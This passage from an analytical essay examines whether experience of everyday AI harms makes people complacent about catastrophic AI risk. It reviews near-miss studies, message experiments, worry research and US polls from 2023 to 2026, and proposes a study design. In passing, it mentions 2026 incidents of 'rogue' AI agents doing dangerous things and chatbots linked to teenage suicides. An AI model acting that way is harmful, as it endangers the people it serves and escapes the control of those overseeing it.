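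A near miss might also affect how people respond to other hazards by changing their general outlook. The increase in optimism that Dillon and Tinsley found was not specific to hurricanes. In the Dorian survey, average aversion to risk in general fell from 3.9 to 2.8 on an 11-point scale. This is the best hint in these studies that one lucky escape could make people careless about an unrelated danger, but fear of the approaching storm may have made people temporarily cautious, and Dillon and Tinsley found no change in willingness to take risks.

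The closest AI equivalent to the near misses in these experiments would be an incident in which a system did something dangerous and chance limited the damage. Some of the agent incidents of 2026 may qualify. The 2012 study suggests that people's reactions to such an incident depend partly on whether they hear that engineers contained it or that it was nearly much worse. The company involved often gives the first account and has an interest in emphasising containment.

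Companies may also believe their own reassuring accounts. Tinsley has written that organisations could learn from near misses and prevent later disasters but often don't, sometimes because of dysfunctional leadership and sometimes for more basic psychological reasons. This evidence supports worrying about complacency inside AI companies more than among the public. Engineers who watch successive versions of a system escape serious trouble repeatedly face roughly the same hazard, as the participants did, whereas a bank customer has to generalise much further, from a blocked payment to a catastrophe.

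## Experiments on messages about AI risk

Researchers have also run experiments in which people read or hear about the risks of AI and then rate their concern. Most of these experiments test warnings. To test the complacency claim, researchers would have to tell people about an AI harm that somebody handled.

### Headlines about extinction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the Distraction Argument, the claim that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people (9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain). Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions on one topic, either existential risks, immediate risks or AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines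 in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' reading would differ in topic but not in tone.

Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact of each would be. The table shows, in points, how the existential headlines changed these ratings. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, and an asterisk marks the effects that stayed significant after they corrected for testing so many.

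| Rating (scale) | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harms (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| The same (1–10) | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harms (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| The same (1–10) | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

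Reading about extinction made participants rate AI as more capable of causing it, but the increase of 0.28 points was only 7 per cent of the scale's range. The effects on immediate harms were inconsistent. The fall of 0.42 in the second study would support the Distraction Argument, and it only just missed significance after the correction (p = 0.051), but there was no sign of it in the larger third study. The results support little more than Hoes's statement, in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, that discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

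Participants thought existential harms less likely than immediate ones but rated the impact of both about the same, even though extinction would be far worse than biased decisions or lost jobs. A ten-point scale may be too short to express the difference. But many people may also think of catastrophe as one more problem with AI and give little weight to its size.

These results are little evidence about the complacency and familiarity claims, which concern the reverse effect, that handling everyday harms makes people less concerned about catastrophic risk. Someone busy fixing leaks may well forget to test the smoke alarm, even if learning that their house might burn down probably wouldn't stop them caring about a leaking tap.

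The experiments contain part of the right test, because the people who read about immediate risks also rated existential ones. Hoes and Gilardi plot those ratings for the third study, but in the article they report effects only for the existential headlines. They have published their data, so anyone could compare this group's ratings with the control group's. That comparison would test the familiarity claim more than the complacency claim, since the headlines described current dangers rather than ones that had been dealt with. Hoes and Gilardi also recorded support for AI policies and whether participants signed a petition. Both are closer to precaution than a rating is, but the article gives no results for them.

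### Which warnings people find compelling

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) base a campaign strategy on the familiarity claim. They argue that campaigners should talk to the public about nearer harms and use the resulting pressure to get rules that also protect against catastrophe.

A study in October 2025 tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. The aim was to find out which messages would make people act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

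Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall and was worst or second-worst for most demographic groups. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI.

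This method ranks messages only against each other, so even the top-ranked message might persuade hardly anyone. Picking a message is also much easier than contacting a politician. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to jobs with politics, and they often saw retraining as their own responsibility. Three messages are also a small sample of a theme, and a single unpopular message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, lowered the average for mental health.

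Messages about weapons of mass destruction, which are also a catastrophic risk, did moderately well, especially among Trump voters and the oldest participants. The poor result for existential risk therefore doesn't apply to every tail risk. One reason may be that people find it easier to picture a weapon than a superintelligent machine.

The message test did not measure whether people who respond to nearer harms also become more concerned about catastrophe. Trippenbach and colleagues say that the shift from one concern to the other is "not automatic", but they describe how it could happen. After teenagers who had confided in chatbots killed themselves, legislators might require testing before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, which would also help against larger harms. Environmental policy grew in a similar way, as separate worries about air quality, biodiversity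 and energy combined into one agenda.

They also come very close to the complacency claim when they warn that a campaign could stall at measures such as parental controls, which "pacify public concern without building institutional capacity".

Trippenbach and colleagues' best evidence of spillover comes from Google searches. In August 2025, searches for "AI suicide" jumped after news coverage of the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian. Searches for "AI regulation" also rose, and searches for "AI extinction" rose slightly. They treat the slight rise as a by-product of the suicide story and argue from it that extinction attracts little interest of its own. But if the story led some people to look up extinction, that is what the familiarity claim predicts. The evidence is weak, since search data are volatile and curiosity isn't the same as concern.

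Two of the four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to mobilise the public on AI risk. The others work for Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. Campaigners have good reason to want an accurate ranking of messages, but they also have reason to hope that popular messages will lead to the policies they want, and the paper has much less evidence about that.

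### Warnings to people who choose to listen

Warnings about extinction can still persuade an interested audience. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people at a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026. Soares, the president of MIRI and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. The audience also asked questions.

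Attendees estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. Of about 180 attendees, 89 answered both before and after. Their average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. The median rose from 50 to 70 per cent, but this exaggerates the change because people chose between broad bands and the median moved up by one band.

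| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

People who knew the arguments best changed their estimates least. This was probably because they had heard most of the talk before and had little reason to change their minds, rather than because of habituation. Their initial estimates were not clearly higher than the newcomers'. The survey measured familiarity with arguments about extinction, not experience of AI scams or fakes, so it does not directly test either of the two claims.

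The audience was also very unusual. Before the talk, 93 per cent already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer to a similar question about the chance of catastrophe was 5 per cent, a tenth of this audience's estimate before the talk. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that the audience was self-selected and may have felt pressure to agree with a speaker they had just heard. The study had no comparison group or later follow-up, one of the two researchers was the speaker, and the fall among experts is based on two people.

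Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, reports a pilot in which people spent about three minutes on educational material about catastrophic AI risks. Afterwards, 79 per cent said they were more concerned. This is weaker evidence than asking people how concerned they are both before and after, because people who have just read a warning can easily guess which answer the researcher hopes for.

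These results are compatible with the message test, in which extinction came last. A warning can change people's beliefs without leading them to sign anything, and people who chose to spend an evening on the subject are easier to persuade than the general public.

### Whether worries compete

One argument against expecting complacency is that worries about AI usually reinforce each other. A parent who learns that a company could not stop its chatbot from harming a teenager has a reason to doubt that the company could control a far more capable system. Unease about one danger may also spread to others, which psychologists call affect generalization. In Hoes and Gilardi's first study, headlines about extinction also made AI seem more capable of immediate harms, though this effect was weaker in the third study. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) finds that people who fear uncontrollable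 AI tend to be more concerned about misinformation. This is only a correlation, and it could also arise because some people worry about everything.

The rival hypothesis, the *finite pool of worry*, is that people have limited emotional resources for worry, so more worry about one threat means less about others (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023, *Examining evidence for the finite pool of worry*). If it holds for AI risks, worry about scams and fakes could lower concern about catastrophe even if nobody addresses those harms.

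Most tests of the hypothesis are about climate change, and the COVID-19 pandemic provided a good opportunity to test it. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, surveyed 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, during lockdown. Of four measures of how serious people thought climate change was, three did not change significantly. The fourth, seriousness for "you and your family", fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. But the share of British tweets that mentioned "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145 to 0.064 per cent. Climate protests and Australian wildfires between the two surveys may have offset some of the pandemic's effect.

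Sisco and colleagues similarly concluded that there may be a finite pool of attention, but that evidence for a finite pool of worry is limited. Elke Weber, who developed the worry hypothesis, is a co-author.

The war in Ukraine is a harsher test of whether people have a finite pool of worry. Błaszczyk and Dyczek (2025), in *Beyond the finite pool of worry*, analysed a telephone survey of 2,014 Ukrainians from autumn 2023. Of those who said the war had completely changed their lives, 56 per cent were highly concerned about extreme weather linked to climate change, compared with 44 per cent of those it had affected least. People in between did not differ clearly from the least affected. A finite pool would predict the reverse, but the study had no survey of the same people from before the war, and some people may give extreme answers to every question.

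Other evidence suggests that some worries do displace others. *Interactions between concerns for the environment and other sources of concern* (2023), which covers 31 European countries, finds that more concern about the economy often reduces concern about the environment, while more concern about the environment often goes with growing concern about the economy. If AI follows this pattern, worry about jobs could reduce worry about extinction, even if talk of extinction leaves worry about jobs intact, as Hoes and Gilardi's results suggest. Jobs was also the most compelling theme in the message test. The comparison is loose, though, because people may link harms from one technology more closely than they link the economy and the environment.

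Support for action may also be more fragile than worry. Błaszczyk and Dyczek cite an experiment by Genschel and colleagues in which Europeans supported climate policies less after messages that mentioned COVID-19 or Russian aggression than after messages about the climate alone. They also cite an experiment in Germany that found no such drop in willingness to support climate action.

Limited attention could matter even if people's capacity for worry is not limited. CU Boulder's *Waning attention to climate change amid pandemic could have lasting effects* (2020) describes a study in which directing people's attention to an environmental risk, even momentarily, made it seem more frightening and more worth reducing. News about deepfakes could therefore lower concern about catastrophe by drawing attention away from it. A survey might miss this effect, because asking about catastrophe directs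 attention back to it.

*From paperclips to bombs*, an analysis of posts on LessWrong, an online forum with a long-standing interest in AI extinction, finds that discussion moved towards tangible risks after ChatGPT's release. Concern with existential risk continued, and most authors wrote about both kinds of risk, but people who had worried about extinction for years are the least likely to forget it. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that, among members of the public who rejected the statement that AI extinction should be a global priority, 36 per cent said other priorities were more important. They often named climate change, so catastrophic AI risk may compete for attention more with other large problems than with AI scams.

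### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have shown people an AI harm being handled well and then measured their concern about catastrophe, though a few come close.

- *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) randomly assigned AI experts one of four readings. Three were warnings, two of them about AI. The baseline was a WIRED article about a technique that could block malicious uses of AI. This is nearly a story about a handled harm, but no group read something neutral, so nobody can tell whether the article itself reassured anyone.
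- *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked people to imagine that their company's AI had feelings, and varied whether safeguards existed. Answers differed clearly between the versions, but the question had nothing to do with catastrophe.
- Zhang's dataset for *Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (2026) comes from an experiment that showed 635 Chinese adults either visible or invisible AI risks. Its listed measures include fear of AI in general but not concern about catastrophe.

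A better test would assign people at random to one of five versions of a news story.

| Version | What people read |
|---|---|
| Neutral | A story that doesn't mention AI |
| Harm only | Criminals use cloned voices to rob bank customers |
| Contained | The same fraud, which new bank checks then stop |
| Lucky | The same fraud, which fails because the criminals make a mistake |
| Uncontained | The same fraud, with losses still growing |

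The most important comparison is between the contained and neutral versions, because the complacency and familiarity claims imply opposite results there. Comparing the contained and uncontained versions would not show which claim is right, because people who read about containment could be less worried than those who read about growing losses and still be more worried than people who read nothing about AI. The lucky version would test whether people mistake luck for good defences, as they did in the near-miss experiments.

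To tell complacency from sensible learning, the researchers should ask about both a much larger attack on bank payments and an AI-designed pathogen. The bank checks are relevant only to the payments attack, so if concern about the pathogen fell just as much, people would be generalising too far.

Participants should give a probability for each catastrophe, say how dangerous it feels, and say which precautions they would support at a stated cost. Letting them donate part of their fee to pandemic prevention would test whether they act on their answers.

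The effect is likely to be small, because people have to carry a lesson from fraud over to something else. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

n ≈ 16/d²

Detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation would require about 1,600 people per group, or 8,000 for all five. Hoes and Gilardi recruited more than that across their three studies, so cost is probably not the main obstacle.

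Reading a single story is very different from living with AI for years. Researchers could send participants a new story each week for two months, then question them again a month after the last story. If they still found no effect, both claims would look doubtful as descriptions of how the public reacts to news. Researchers would need a separate study of engineers and regulators who handle such harms themselves.

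## What polls show about concern and priority

Nobody has run that experiment, but pollsters have asked Americans about AI throughout the years they have lived with AI scams, fakes and cheating. Concern about catastrophe should have fallen over those years if the complacency claim is right, or risen and become more of a political priority if the familiarity claim is right.

Polls are a weak test of either claim, because much else changed over the same period and few pollsters have repeated the same question. Our World in Data, a website that charts long-run trends, notes that comparable long-term data on opinion about AI is rare.

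### Fear of extinction since 2023

In April 2023, the polling company YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". Forty-six per cent were very or somewhat concerned. The share was 43 per cent when YouGov (2023) repeated the question that November. Nanji's *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports that it was 36 per cent a year later. It rose from 37 to 43 per cent between March and June 2025 (YouGov, 2025) and was 45 per cent in the spring of 2026 (YouGov, 2026).

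| When YouGov asked | Very or somewhat concerned | Very concerned | People surveyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% | 19% | 20,810 |
| November 2023 | 43% | 18% | 1,989 |
| November–December 2024 | 36% | – | 1,110 |
| March 2025 | 37% | – | – |
| June 2025 | 43% | 16% | 1,112 |
| March–April 2026 | 45% | 18% | 1,099 |
| September 2026 | 61% of liberals, 44% of conservatives | – | – |

The September figures come from YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. It reports that in 2023, 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned. If moderates fell between the two groups in September, roughly half of all Americans were concerned, but that is an inference.

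The share of Americans who feared extinction fell and then recovered, and by the spring of 2026 it was about the same as three years earlier. Neither claim predicts this pattern.

Some of the movement is chance. A simple random sample of *n* people has a margin of error of about 0.98/√n, or 3.0 percentage points for the 1,099 people in the 2026 survey. But YouGov counts some respondents more than others so that the sample matches the population, and unequal weights make a sample less informative. If the weights average one and have a standard deviation of *s*, the margin becomes:

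0.98 × √((1 + s²)/n)

With YouGov's *s* of 0.809, the margin of error for one poll is 3.8 points. The margin for a difference between two such polls is √2 times as large, or about 5.4 points. The rise from 36 to 45 per cent is well outside that margin and very unlikely to be chance. The rise from 37 to 43 only just exceeds it, and the difference between 43 and 45 is too small to distinguish from chance.

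These margins don't cover errors that come from who takes part. YouGov selects respondents from an opt-in panel of people who have signed up to answer surveys for payment. Weighting can correct for having too many graduates or too few young people, but not for differences between volunteers and other people of the same age and education. For example, people who enjoy online surveys might also enjoy using chatbots.

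YouGov's volunteers don't seem to be unusually keen on AI. In the 2026 survey, 26 per cent of them said they never used AI tools. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), only 16 per cent had not used AI in the past month, though the question was different. The centre describes its panel as probability-based, meaning that people join through random selection. A bias that stays the same from poll to poll also cancels out when we compare them, so YouGov's trend is more reliable than the level in any single poll.

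### How much the wording matters

The level of concern that polls find depends heavily on the question. In September 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 per cent of Americans were concerned about a threat to human survival. A few months earlier, a poll for the magazine The Argument, described in Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), found that 27 per cent of registered voters thought extinction from AI likely. The table adds a Politico poll, reported in Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), and two more YouGov polls, one from *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* and one that asked people to compare AI with other threats (YouGov, 2025).

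| Poll | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | They are concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |
| Politico, September 2026 | There is at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% |
| YouGov, spring 2026 | They are concerned that AI will cause the end of the human race | 45% |
| YouGov, early 2026 | They are concerned that a technology will cause the end of the human race | 41% |
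| The Argument, May–June 2026 | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| YouGov, August 2025 | AI is one of the likeliest causes of human extinction (up to three choices) | 16% |

Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 3 per cent could honestly say both that they are concerned about a potential threat and that extinction is unlikely. They would count as worried under Quinnipiac's question but not under The Argument's.

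The option to say "not sure" also affects the results. In the spring of 2026, 18 per cent of YouGov's respondents chose it, while about 2 per cent of Quinnipiac's gave no answer. Among people who gave an opinion, 54 per cent were concerned in YouGov's poll and 74 per cent in Quinnipiac's. Differences in wording and methods, and the six months between the polls, could all help explain the remaining 20-point gap.

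Common Dreams reported Politico's 63 per cent under the headline *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. That figure combines 26 per cent who called the risk only moderate, 20 per cent who called it significant, and 17 per cent who thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity.

The two polls with the most similar wording show why the answers shouldn't be taken too literally. AI is a technology, so the share of people who fear that "a technology" will end the human race should be at least as large as the share who fear that AI will. Fear of nuclear weapons should make it larger still. Instead, it was slightly smaller. The difference is within the margin of error, but there is no sign of the expected increase. People seem to respond to the picture that a question brings to mind.

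Far fewer people single out AI when they have to compare it with other threats. In August 2025, 55 per cent chose nuclear war as one of the most likely causes of human extinction, 34 per cent climate change, 26 per cent a pandemic and 22 per cent an asteroid, all ahead of AI. Two months earlier, 43 per cent had said they were concerned about AI ending the human race. Many people evidently worry about AI but don't consider it the main danger.

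These differences make it risky to infer a trend from different polls. Comparing The Argument's 27 per cent in June with Quinnipiac's 73 per cent in September would suggest that fear had risen sharply, but neither pollster measured such a rise.

### Why concern fell and then rose

The fall to 2024 may be partly an effect of how YouGov asked. In 2023 the question was one of YouGov's quick daily questions, but from late 2024 it appeared in longer surveys about AI. The biggest drop in the series, from 43 to 36 per cent, coincides with this change. In the spring of 2026 the extinction question was the thirtieth reported, after others about deepfakes, weapons, lost jobs and whether AI might become conscious. A long list of nearer problems could make extinction seem remote by comparison, though it could also put people in a gloomy mood. The later rise is easier to trust because YouGov kept the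 longer format.

A survey series with a more consistent method shows no such fall. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports how Americans have felt since 2021 about the growing use of AI in daily life. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38 per cent in 2022 to 52 per cent in 2023, then stayed at 51, 50 and 52 per cent. Pew's question is about daily life rather than extinction, so fear of extinction could have fallen without changing Pew's figure. But if people had got used to AI, we would expect Pew's figure to have fallen first.

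Habituation is also hard to reconcile with the recovery. In the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), the share of Americans who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37 to 51 per cent between April 2025 and March 2026, while the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44 to 55 per cent. People also don't seem to have got used to deepfakes, the best-known small harm. The share of YouGov's respondents who were *very* concerned about them rose from 58 per cent in March 2025 to 63 per cent that June, and was still 63 per cent in the spring of 2026.

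Fading news coverage is a more plausible explanation for the fall in concern. YouGov ran its first poll less than two weeks after a widely reported open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. If people worry about extinction mainly when they have recently heard a warning, concern would be high after such a letter and lower in a quieter year. Scams and how they are handled would then have little effect on it. YouGov's polls are too far apart to test this properly.

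Since 2023, the clearest difference has been political, with concern rising by 19 points among liberals and falling by one point among conservatives. If liberals make up about three in ten adults, their change alone would raise the national figure by nearly six points. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a similar divide in September 2026, when 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

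One possible reason is that liberals came to associate AI with a president they oppose. Blaze Media reports that Donald Trump rejected a slowdown because he wanted America to lead the AI race, while the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on developing superintelligence. If party loyalty is behind the change, the change has little to do with how anyone handled AI fraud and could reverse under a different president. Conservatives' fear of extinction barely changed over three years of small harms, which is a problem for both claims.

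The party divide is smaller on other questions. In Politico's poll, 17 per cent on each side thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, and 61 per cent on the right and 72 per cent on the left saw at least a moderate risk. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that views of AI did not closely follow age or party. The Annenberg survey suggests that the parties disagree more about government than about AI itself. In the summer of 2026, 41 per cent of Democrats and 36 per cent of Republicans expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over ten years, but 80 per cent of Democrats and 58 per cent of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate it. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, published after a week of warnings about AI in September 2026, reports growing worry in Britain, which American politics can't explain.

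The agent incidents of summer 2026 could explain only part of the most recent rise, because fear of extinction had recovered to 45 per cent before they happened. If about half of Americans were concerned by September, the further rise was around five points, which could be due to chance. Quinnipiac's 73 per cent came after the news about rogue agents, but a single result can't show whether that news raised it. On the question Quinnipiac did repeat, the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in daily life barely changed, from 55 per cent in March to 53 per cent in September.

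The Annenberg panel is the best source on change over a few months, because the centre interviewed 1,241 people twice, in February–March and June–July 2026. This largely avoids the differences that can arise between two separate samples because they include different people. The share expecting AI to harm the country barely changed, falling by 1.4 points, with a 95 per cent interval from a fall of 5.1 to a rise of 2.3. However, the second round ended on 19 July, too early to capture most of the reaction to that summer's incidents.

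Individual answers were less stable. People's answers about AI's effect on the country had a correlation of 0.64 between the two rounds, where 1 would mean everybody kept their place relative to everybody else. Quite a few people had changed their minds within four months or had never had a firm opinion.

YouGov's figures fit one prediction of the familiarity claim, that concern about small and large harms should rise together. Between December 2024 and June 2025, the share of Americans expecting AI to have a negative effect on society rose from 34 to 47 per cent, while fear of extinction rose from 36 to 43 per cent. Both then changed little, reaching 46 and 45 per cent in the spring of 2026. But we would see the same pattern if people had soured on AI companies in general, or if liberals had turned against everything connected with AI. The polls are better evidence against the complacency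 claim than for the familiarity claim's explanation of why concern rose.

### Younger and older people

Pew's average stayed stable because large changes in opposite directions offset each other. The table shows the share of each age group that was more concerned than excited about AI in daily life.

| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
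| 2022 | 38% | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
| 2023 | 52% | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| 2024 | 51% | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| 2025 | 50% | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| 2026 | 52% | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

Concern among adults under 30 rose by 13 points in three years. They have also heard the most about AI. In the Annenberg survey, 89 per cent had heard at least a moderate amount, compared with 69 per cent of people aged 65 and over. This counts against the idea that exposure makes people less concerned.

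Young people may worry more about their careers than about scams or fakes. The share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61 to 73 per cent between 2024 and 2026. In May 2026, CBS News (2026) found that younger Americans were somewhat less likely than older ones to expect job losses, and suggested that they might be more familiar with AI. Pew's survey a month later doesn't support this, since under-30s were as likely to expect fewer jobs as people aged 30 to 64, and more likely than people over 65. Young people's concern is also weak evidence about how people react to handled harms, because nobody has yet dealt with the loss of careers.

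Among people aged 50 to 64, by contrast, the share who were more concerned than excited fell from 59 per cent in 2023 to 47 per cent in 2026, the clearest sign of falling concern in any of these polls. The share who were more excited than concerned rose only from 7 to 8 per cent. Most of the change was towards being equally concerned and excited, which is roughly what we'd expect if AI had come to seem ordinary.

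Some of the drop is due to ageing. Over three years, about a fifth of a 15-year age group grows too old for it and is replaced by younger people. Here the newcomers came from a group in which only 48 per cent were concerned in 2023, so their arrival would lower the older group's figure by about two points. Habituation is a reasonable explanation for the remaining drop of around ten points, but Pew did not ask these people about catastrophe, and someone can become less worried about chatbots while still fearing superintelligence.

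### People who use AI and people who know about it

People who often use AI are more positive about it. In a June 2025 YouGov poll, 51 per cent of Americans who used AI at least weekly expected it to have a positive effect on society, and 27 per cent expected a negative one. Weekly users were about a third of the sample, which implies that roughly 14 per cent of the other respondents expected a positive effect and roughly 56 per cent a negative one.

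The Annenberg survey shows the same pattern, and also how it changed between the two rounds in 2026.

| Use of AI in the past month | Expect a negative effect on the country: Feb–Mar | June–July | Oppose a new data centre in their area: Feb–Mar | June–July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 54% | 53% | 64% |
| Once, twice or a few times | 47% | 40% | 48% | 60% |
| Many times or almost daily | 34% | 29% | 48% | 60% |

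This could mean that using AI reassures people, as the research on decisions from experience would predict. But people who dislike AI also avoid it. Between the two rounds, the share of Americans who had not used AI in the past month rose from 16 to 21 per cent, and non-users became more negative while users became less negative. Both groups would shift this way if people who had turned against AI stopped using it and so became non-users. The groups are also small enough that the changes within them could be chance.

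How much people used AI made little difference to their opinions about data centres, the large buildings full of computers that AI runs on. Opposition to a new data centre nearby rose by 11 or 12 points among non-users, light users and heavy users.

People who say they know a great deal about AI seem to be more afraid that it will cause human extinction. In YouGov's poll from late 2024, 49 per cent of them were concerned about AI ending the human race, compared with 36 per cent of everyone. The group was probably small. In Quinnipiac's poll in April 2025, 12 per cent of adults said they knew a great deal about AI. The same share of YouGov's sample would be about 130 people, with a margin of error of at least nine points. This group is probably more concerned than the public as a whole, but the size of the gap is very uncertain.

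People who say they know a great deal about AI aren't necessarily well informed. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) quotes the researcher Ognyanova, who with colleagues surveyed 5,154 adults and concluded that using AI seems to raise confidence much faster than knowledge. Having worked in the technology industry is a slightly better measure of knowledge, and it made little difference to people's concern. In early 2026, 43 per cent of people who had ever worked in the industry were concerned that a technology would end the human race, compared with 41 per cent of all Americans.

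Frequent users of AI are calmer about its effect on society, while people who think they know AI well are more afraid of extinction. These results are compatible. Someone who uses AI without trouble may come to see it as helpful without learning anything about rare disasters, and someone who reads a lot about AI will have seen more warnings about extinction. A person can also be both impressed and frightened by AI's power. Pollsters who want to test the complacency claim should therefore ask separately about use and exposure to warnings. They would also need to ask whether people have experienced harm from AI and how it ended, which none of the questions described here covers.

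### Believing in extinction without making it a priority

People can believe in a danger and still be complacent about it. The most direct evidence of this is The Argument's poll. Between 29 May and 3 June 2026, its pollsters asked 3,008 registered voters about extinction and about the issues that mattered most to them. Of these voters, 27 per cent thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction was likely but did not name AI as a top issue.

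Believing that AI will probably end humanity seems to have had almost no effect on whether voters made it a priority. Of all voters, 27 per cent thought extinction likely and 25 per cent thought so without naming AI as a top issue, which leaves about 2 per cent who did both. That is roughly 7 per cent of those who thought extinction likely, compared with 5 or 6 per cent of everyone else. The comparison is approximate because the published figures are rounded.

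Jain, The Argument's director of political data, and Kobe Yank-Jacobs argue that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see it in their own lives. Both expect opinion to move quickly once that happens. Jain compares this with the end of the national right to abortion. Polls had shown that ending it was unpopular, but Republicans lost support over it only after it happened. Yank-Jacobs worries that it may take a crisis to make AI a priority.

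One result in the poll supports their view. Voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, where workers are already most exposed to AI. People seem more willing to act on a danger they can see. This is a problem for catastrophic risk, because by the time the danger is visible, it may be too late to correct.

A low ranking doesn't prove complacency. When a poll question allows only two issues, AI competes with the cost of living, and a voter who would put AI third looks the same as one who has never thought about it. Some voters may see no difference between the candidates on AI, or believe that no government can stop it. Others may expect extinction, but in a distant century. Still others may not have meant "likely" very seriously, in which case there is less real belief in extinction than the polls suggest, and disbelief would explain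 part of the gap between concern and priority.

There is better evidence against the explanation that people give AI a low priority because they think somebody has it under control. In March 2026, only 13 per cent of Americans told Quinnipiac that the government was doing enough to regulate AI, and 74 per cent said it was not, up from 69 per cent a year earlier. In September, 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Most Americans, then, do not believe that AI is under control, as the complacency claim assumes. If they give too little priority to catastrophic risk, it is more likely because other problems compete for their attention, or because they have become resigned, as people could after living with unsolved cheating and fraud.

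People support precautions when pollsters propose them. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86 per cent wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Thirty per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. But respondents don't have to give anything up to agree with a pollster. A CBS News poll the same month found that most Americans wanted slower development and also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. Few politicians could satisfy both wishes, and it is hard to tell from the polls which one voters would give up.

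### AI in the midterm elections

AI was an issue in many campaigns for the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, mostly because of data centres. According to early exit poll results in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, and large majorities nationally and in the closest Senate contests opposed having one in their community. Candidates such as Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio, and Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship of Texas, made the issue central to their campaigns.

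Voters readily call an issue a "major factor," though. In the main exit poll results from CBS News (2026), roughly nine in ten said this about government corruption, and about as many said it about the cost of living. When voters had to pick one most important issue from a list, the economy came first and the state of democracy second.

Among the people Annenberg interviewed twice, the share opposed to a new data centre in their area rose by 12.5 points in about four months (95 per cent interval 9.0 to 16.1). It rose from 57 to 69 per cent among Democrats and from 39 to 54 per cent among Republicans. The same people's general views of AI changed far less.

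Much of this opposition to data centres is about local effects. CBS News polls earlier in the year found that people worried about effects on the environment and resources. Common Dreams reports a September Associated Press poll in which about 60 per cent of voters supported limits on new data centres, with concern about water supplies and electricity prices. Voters who thought AI would do more harm than good were also more opposed to data centres than those who thought it would help society.

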